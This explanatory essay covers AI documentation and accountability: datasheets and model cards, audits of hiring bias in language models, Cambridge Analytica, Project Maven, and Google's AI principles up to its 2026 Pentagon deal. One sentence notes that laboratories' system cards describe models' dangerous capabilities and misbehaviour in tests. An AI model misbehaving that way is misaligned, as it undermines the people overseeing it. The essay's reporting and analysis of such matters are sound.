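Gebru and colleagues filled in a datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a 2007 face recognition benchmark with 13,233 photographs from news sites. For the question about subpopulations, they reported that 77.5% of the people were male and 83.5% were white. These figures were not in the original release; other researchers had produced them years later by paying crowd workers to label the faces.

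Gebru and colleagues also tested the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The product teams tended to avoid a separate section on legal and ethical considerations, so the researchers moved those questions into the other sections. On the advice of lawyers, they replaced questions about compliance with factual ones. They opposed automating the process because they wanted dataset creators to think about the questions, preferably before collecting any data.

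Writing a datasheet takes time, and Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that it can expose an organisation to legal risk. That risk is a serious obstacle in hiring, because a rejected applicant could use the datasheet as evidence against the company.

### Model cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a companion document for trained models. They posted the paper in the month of the Reuters story and presented it at the second FAT* conference in January 2019. Gebru and Raji, who had worked on the face-analysis audits, were among the co-authors. A *model card* is one or two pages long and states what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups. It has nine sections:

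1. Model details, such as the developer, date and version
2. Intended use, including uses to avoid
3. Factors that may affect performance, such as demographic groups, cameras and lighting
4. Metrics
5. Evaluation data
6. Training data
7. Quantitative analyses, with results for each group and for combinations of groups
8. Ethical considerations
9. Caveats and recommendations

Mitchell and colleagues explain why combinations matter by recounting a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. Emma DeGraffenreid argued that the company's hiring discriminated against Black women. The judges replied that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But all the secretaries were white and all the Black factory workers were men.

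One of the paper's two sample cards is for a program that detects smiles. The intended uses include finding smiling photos automatically and describing pictures to blind people, and the card warns against using it to detect emotions. Mitchell and colleagues tested the program on photographs of celebrities, using four error measures. Overall, all four were between 4% and 14%. The breakdown by age and sex showed that the program missed more smiles among men than among women. Its *false discovery rate*, the share of "smiling" labels that were wrong, was much higher for older men than for any other group.

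Mitchell and colleagues suggest that training on more images of older men may help, but it may not, because a false discovery rate depends on the base rate, as predictive value did in the COMPAS dispute. If the program mislabels 10% of smiling faces and 10% of unsmiling ones, 10% of its "smiling" labels are wrong in a group where half the people are smiling, and 31% are wrong in a group where only a fifth are. The card also gives false positive rates, which don't depend on how many people smile, so a reader can check which explanation fits.

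Google later published model cards for some of its own products. The *Face Detection* card covers performance by perceived gender, age and skin tone, and by face size and angle.

### Would they have helped at Amazon?

A datasheet's question about subpopulations could have exposed the male majority in Amazon's data. Résumés rarely state a person's sex, but a rough count based on first names would have been enough. Another question is whether the data are representative of a larger set, and Amazon's past applicants were not representative of everyone who could do the jobs. The question about labels may have been the most useful, because the team would have had to write down what counted as success for the models.

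A model card could have shown the gap in ratings only if it reported the share of each group that received a high rating, ideally among applicants whom someone had independently judged to be qualified. Error rates alone could miss the gap. In the hypothetical company above, a program that perfectly reproduced the managers' decisions would have an error rate of zero for both sexes, because it is tested against those decisions, but it would still recommend 20% of men and 10% of women. The card's overall accuracy figures might also have shown that the results were close to random, which would have been reason enough to stop.

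Neither a datasheet nor a model card would have identified "executed" as a proxy for gender. A table can show that men get higher ratings, but someone still has to find out which of the 50,000 terms are responsible.

Amazon probably also had the information already. It knew about the bias by 2015 without using any standard form, and the team apparently kept working on the tool for another year or more. Published documents would mainly have helped outsiders, but Amazon had little reason to publish anything about a secret internal tool. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and they also recommend outside audits.

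Even public documentation can go unread. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, surveyed the data used in more than 500 articles on fairness and found that the third most popular dataset was German Credit, a set of loan records. Many researchers used it to study discrimination by sex, including in 2020 and 2021, although a 2019 report had shown that the data do not reliably record sex. If specialists in fairness overlook such a warning, busy software developers probably will too.

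### What developers document

Model cards became common, but most are incomplete. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In October 2022, fewer than half of the site's roughly 75,000 models had a card, but those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Of the 32,111 cards, 74.3% had a section on training, 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% of cards covered limitations and 47% covered evaluation. Evaluations tended to give one figure for the whole test set, without the breakdown by group that was the main point of the original proposal.

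Developers do have some incentive to write better cards. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and downloads rose moderately compared with similar models. Each card took about 40 minutes to write.

There is little sign of improvement since then. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used software to extract documentation for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each, and found a declared dataset for 39% and limitations for about 17%. The software may have missed information in ordinary prose, and the sample differs from the earlier one, so the two studies are only roughly comparable. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that many mentioned bias, safety and limitations but few discussed them in depth.

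The leading AI laboratories now publish *system cards* with their main models. These are far longer than the one or two pages Mitchell and colleagues had in mind, and much of their text covers dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour in tests.

The law now requires some documentation. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and California's AB 2013 has a similar rule for generative AI. Like a datasheet, the summary required in California covers sources, cleaning and personal information, but it doesn't have to break the data down by sex or race, so a company could comply without revealing that most of its data came from men.

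*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes rules that apply to hiring software. The AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk and requires assessments and monitoring, and New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software most large American companies use, must face class-action claims that it discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

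### Language models as recruiters

Gao and colleagues also tested 14 language models as recruiters. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented pairs of applicants with the same education and work history. In each pair, one name suggested a Black person and the other a white person, or one suggested a man and the other a woman. They asked each model for a "yes" or "no" on whether an applicant should get a phone interview. For each model, they used 24,024 pairs to compare results by race and 48,048 to compare them by sex.

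The table shows the gaps for five of the models, in percentage points. A positive number means the model favoured white or male names.

| | White minus Black | Men minus women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model to favour men, as Amazon's tool reportedly had. Of the 12 newer models tested for sex bias, ten favoured women, by up to 5.8 points, and two showed no clear difference. No newer model significantly favoured white names, and several favoured Black ones. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear difference on either measure.

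Gao and colleagues think the reversal may come from the further training that companies give models to improve their behaviour, but they did not test this. They also included only one model from 2023, which is weak evidence about a whole generation of models. The results provide little evidence about a system like Amazon's, which learned from one company's applicants. An employer that trained a current model on its own past decisions could bring the old bias back.

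Other audits suggest results depend heavily on the method. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical triage, in which applications differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. Whether the models rated applicants or ranked them mattered about as much as demographic differences did. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that adding a name to a résumé raised the scores from some models and lowered those from others.

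*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that gender bias also depended on whether a job advertisement used assertive or cooperative language. Some models favoured non-white candidates when the advertisement used inclusive language, and some penalised them when it stressed cultural fit. Employers therefore can't rely on a single published figure for a model, and would have to test it with their own advertisements and instructions.

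## What companies promised: Cambridge Analytica, Project Maven and Google's AI Principles

Two controversies in the spring of 2018 were about how companies collected data and what they used AI for, whereas audits, datasheets and model cards concern how well a system works, and for whom. Facebook had let a quiz app collect data on tens of millions of people who had never used the app, and Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage. After thousands of its employees protested, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, which it kept until February 2025.

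### Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018, British and American newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. The data came from thisisyourdigitallife, a personality quiz app made by Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic. In a closing letter to Parliament, Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), explained how the app worked.

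About 300,000 people used the app and gave it access to their Facebook data. The app also collected data on their friends, except those who had changed their privacy settings to prevent it. Facebook put the total at up to 87 million people, or about 290 for each person who had given permission. Kogan used the quiz and the pages people had "liked" to model the personality traits of the app's users and their friends.

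His company sold data on about 30 million American voters to Cambridge Analytica, which used names, dates of birth and locations to match the data with voter and consumer records it already held. Each voter's profile could include their address, likely party and predicted personality. Cambridge Analytica then grouped similar people as possible audiences for political advertising.

Facebook had rules against this but did little to enforce them. In April 2014, it reduced what apps could learn about users' friends, with a grace period for existing apps that ended in May 2015. Kogan asked the next month to keep his wider access after that date. Facebook refused because the request broke its terms of service, but it left the app running in the meantime, and he went on collecting data to sell. In 2017, Cambridge Analytica's director sent Facebook a signed certificate stating that the firm had deleted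 all the data. The ICO later found that the firm's staff were unsure how well the deletion had worked. It fined Facebook £500,000, and the US Federal Trade Commission imposed a $5 billion penalty in 2019.

It is unclear whether the targeting worked. The ICO found that Cambridge Analytica mostly used standard methods and freely available software. Its models had some success with people in the training data but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some employees doubted the company's public claims. The ICO could not establish whether any campaign had used Kogan's data, and it did not measure whether the advertisements changed anyone's vote.

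It also concluded that nobody could have used Kogan's data in the Brexit referendum, because the data he shared with the firm covered American voters. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) criticized pro-Brexit figures for presenting a letter of limited scope as proof that nobody had done anything wrong.

The wrong in the Cambridge Analytica case was using people's data without their consent. Comparing the personality model's error rates across groups would not have revealed this, and a more accurate model would have made the intrusion worse. The model's weaknesses do not excuse the collection, because people lost control of their data whether or not anyone managed to influence them with it.

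### Project Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. It wanted software to pick out vehicles and other objects in the footage. Google provided open-source object recognition software already available to its cloud customers. According to 9to5Google, the company stressed that the software would handle only unclassified data and flag images for people to review.

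In April 2018, *The New York Times* published a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, from more than 3,100 employees. South Asia Citizens Wire's *We believe that Google should not be in the business of war* (2018) reproduces the letter's two demands, that Google cancel Project Maven immediately and that it "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

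Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had already assured staff that the technology would not launch weapons or, as BGR reported, "operate or fly drones". The employees replied that once Google had delivered the technology, the military could easily use it to help with those tasks. Google also called the work "non-offensive" and said that most people had signed before the company had a chance to explain, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*.

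"Non-offensive" is accurate if it refers only to what the software does, which is flag objects in video. But Beatrice Nolan (2026) explains in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the Pentagon used the analysis to help choose targets. A person still made each decision, based partly on what the software had flagged.

In May, academics published the *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, organised by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They argued that human analysts might soon be removed from the process, because the technology could become a basis for automated target recognition and autonomous weapons. They also feared that Google might combine its data on people's everyday lives with military surveillance data. As with Cambridge Analytica, data that people had shared for one purpose would then be used for another.

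Gizmodo reported at the time that about a dozen employees had resigned, while Beatrice Nolan writes that "several" did. By June, more than 4,000 employees had signed the letter, and Google had reportedly decided not to renew the contract, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. This only partly met the first demand, because Google let the contract run out rather than cancelling it.

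### The principles of June 2018

On 7 June, Google responded to the demand for a policy with a set of *AI principles*, a public statement of what a company will and will not do with AI. Its seven objectives were that AI should be socially beneficial, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, incorporate privacy, uphold high standards of scientific excellence, and be available for uses that accord with the principles. The objectives are broad, although Google called them "concrete standards". In the one on bias, for example, Google acknowledges that telling fair from unfair bias "is not always simple" and does not define fairness, so both sides of the COMPAS dispute could have endorsed it.

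Google also named four kinds of application it would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, though where there was a material risk of harm it would go ahead if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose or implementation is to injure people or "directly facilitate" injury
- technologies for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
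- anything meant for a purpose that conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

The weapons exclusion would clearly rule out a missile guidance system, but it applies much less clearly to Maven, the project that led Google to write it. The software's immediate purpose was to identify objects, and an analyst and a commander stood between its output and any strike, so Google could have argued that it did not "directly facilitate" injury. An employee could have replied that the Pentagon implemented it to choose targets. Both readings fit the text, so the exclusion would not have settled the dispute.

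The exclusion for surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms" is even vaguer. The phrase could refer to what governments commonly do, which would permit a great deal because most governments conduct surveillance, or to the right to privacy in human rights treaties, which could forbid much of the same activity. Google did not say which it meant or who would decide.

The company also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Veterans' healthcare is an easy case, but search and rescue is harder because software that finds a stranded hiker in aerial video can also find a target for an attack. The Next Web's *Google’s principles for developing AI aren’t good enough* (2018) complained that the policy left "more wiggle room than a pair of clown pants". That is fair for most of the text but too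 harsh on the weapons exclusion, which was fairly clear about central cases and vague about borderline ones.

Microsoft had published six principles in January 2018, in *The Future Computed*: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The principles did not rule out any application, and in October Microsoft said it would keep selling technology to the US military.

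### Can principles restrain a company?

An argument that published principles will restrain a company needs four premises:

1. The text is specific enough to forbid something the company might want to do.
2. Employees or outsiders can see when the company breaks it.
3. Breaking it costs the company more than keeping it.
4. The company cannot easily rewrite it.

Google's weapons exclusion met the requirement for specific wording, at least in clear cases. Detecting a breach is harder, because contracts are usually confidential and the public learned about Maven only through leaks. In its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019), Google reported that more than 10,000 employees had taken training on unfair bias in machine learning. The training may well help, but outsiders cannot use that figure to judge whether any contract complies with the principles. A model card is easier to check,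 because someone with access to the model can repeat the tests.

In 2018, the pressure on companies to keep their promises came mostly from staff. Google was competing for scarce engineers, and the protesters warned that Maven would damage the company's ability to hire them. That pressure depends on the job market, which can change. Google had also written its AI principles alone and could revise them without anyone else's agreement. The original announcement mentioned "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time".

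Critics came to call it *ethics washing* when a company or government publishes ethical principles to improve its image or put off regulation without changing what it does. In 2019, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge against guidelines from a European Commission expert group he belonged to. He had helped draft a list of uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including autonomous weapons, and said the group had weakened it under pressure from industry.

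The best reply to this charge is that Google did turn down work. In October 2018, it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, attributes this decision to the principles. Google said that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and also that it lacked government certifications required for parts of the contract. The missing certifications make the withdrawal weaker evidence. In December 2018, Google also said it would not yet sell a general-purpose face recognition service, and that it wanted any use of the technology to fit its principles. Amazon was selling such a service to police at the time, so Google probably gave up some revenue.

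Project Nimbus is evidence on the other side. In 2021, while all four exclusions were in force, Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to Israel's public bodies. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that the contract barred both companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular government entities. Google has said that the work is "not directed at" sensitive or classified military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence. But under those contract terms, Google would have given up its main means of enforcing such a limit, which is refusing service.

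From 2018 to 2024, Google's principles seem to have affected some decisions, mainly where the work was plainly military or the product was new, but they did not prevent Nimbus. "Ethics washing" is therefore too simple a description of those years.

### The revision of 2025

On 4 February 2025, Google replaced the principles. *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, names three new "core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It does not mention that Google had removed the exclusions on weapons and surveillance.

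Two of the four exclusions survive in a softer form in the current text of Google's *AI Principles*, which commits the company to applications whose likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" and to oversight that aligns with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google removed the other two, the only ones that named a kind of product.

Google gave several reasons in the post. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology that billions of people use, and governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks. Google also thought that democracies should win the global competition for leadership in AI, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together to support national security.

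The growth of AI is a reason to revise the principles, but it does not explain why weapons needed less restriction than before. National security is a more relevant reason. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, cited it in a later interview that Turner quotes. He said that the world had become more dangerous and that Google needed to work with governments. But he also said that "nothing's changed about our principles", because their core had always been to weigh benefits against harms.

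Alex Turner, a former research scientist at the laboratory, answered that a principle is something people commit to in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later. His argument is the stronger one, because although the 2018 text included a test of benefits against harms, its exclusion of weapons applied whatever the result. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, said he was "very disappointed" by the change and guessed that the company feared the Trump administration would treat it badly.

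Hassabis has made a stronger argument elsewhere. He doubts that anyone can set bright lines years in advance, because they will probably be in the wrong places. Google's trouble with Maven supports him, since it was unclear whether the company's exclusion covered Maven, the project that prompted it. But a company can revise a bad rule without deleting it. Turner drafted a 25-page proposal that would have allowed missile defence and most intelligence analysis. It would have ruled out choosing and attacking human targets without human control over each engagement, and using AI to profile people who are not already under investigation.

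### The Pentagon contract of 2026

In early 2026, the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and told military contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

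On 27 April, Google signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). The parties agreed that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful operations, and must help adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

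Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that the limits are not enforceable. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, said OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon seemed to include a guarantee against some kinds of mass domestic surveillance that Google's contract lacks. He added that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

The word "lawful" may also rule out less than people expect. American agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice could amount to mass surveillance. Cambridge Analytica also built its profiles largely from data it had bought.

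Google still declines some military work. In February, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Its official reason was a lack of resources. The company appears to distinguish between selling a general-purpose model and building a weapon to order, as it did in both versions of its principles.

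That makes some sense, because a company knows what a custom weapon is for. A DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal told Beatrice Nolan that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run on a drone. But the military can use a general-purpose model to choose targets without running it on a drone. Google would not normally find out about such a use on a classified network, so it cannot weigh that use's benefits against its harms, as its current principles require.

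Nearly 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal before it was final, and about 1,000 had signed by early May. According to Quartz (2026), they argued that Google could avoid contributing to such harms only by refusing all classified work, because the harms might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". They also wanted Google to disclose its military contracts and set up an ethics board that included staff. Google went ahead with the deal and told employees that it "proudly" works with the military.

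Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, gave *Fortune* some reasons why protest was less effective than in 2018. Layoffs have weakened tech workers, managers hope AI will replace some engineers, and Google has closed many of the internal mailing lists that staff once used to organise. A refusal by Google would not have kept AI out of classified work, because other companies had already accepted similar terms. In 2018, the main threat to Google was that its engineers would leave, but by 2026 it also risked government retaliation, as Anthropic's treatment had shown.

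Google could not rewrite the public pledge that Hassabis, chief scientist Jeff Dean and DeepMind as an organisation signed in 2018 to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner argues that signatories who stayed after the deal should explain how it fits the pledge, renounce the pledge or resign. They could answer that failing to forbid a use is not the same as supporting it. The pledge has no procedure for settling that question and no penalty for violations. Dean left in August to found a company, but there is no public evidence that he left because of the contract.

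The protests continued through the year. DeepMind staff in Britain voted in May to unionise (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Turner left over the deal. In October, two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned over military work. Liguori had worked on making power grids more efficient. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes her objections to Google's contracts with both the United States and Israel.

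Google told the BBC that it reviews such contracts under a consistent process that includes its AI principles, according to 王's (2026) Chinese summary in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*. Liguori said her own contract effectively barred her from criticising Google for life, but she spoke to reporters anyway. By early November, according to Breese, her case had helped force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff.
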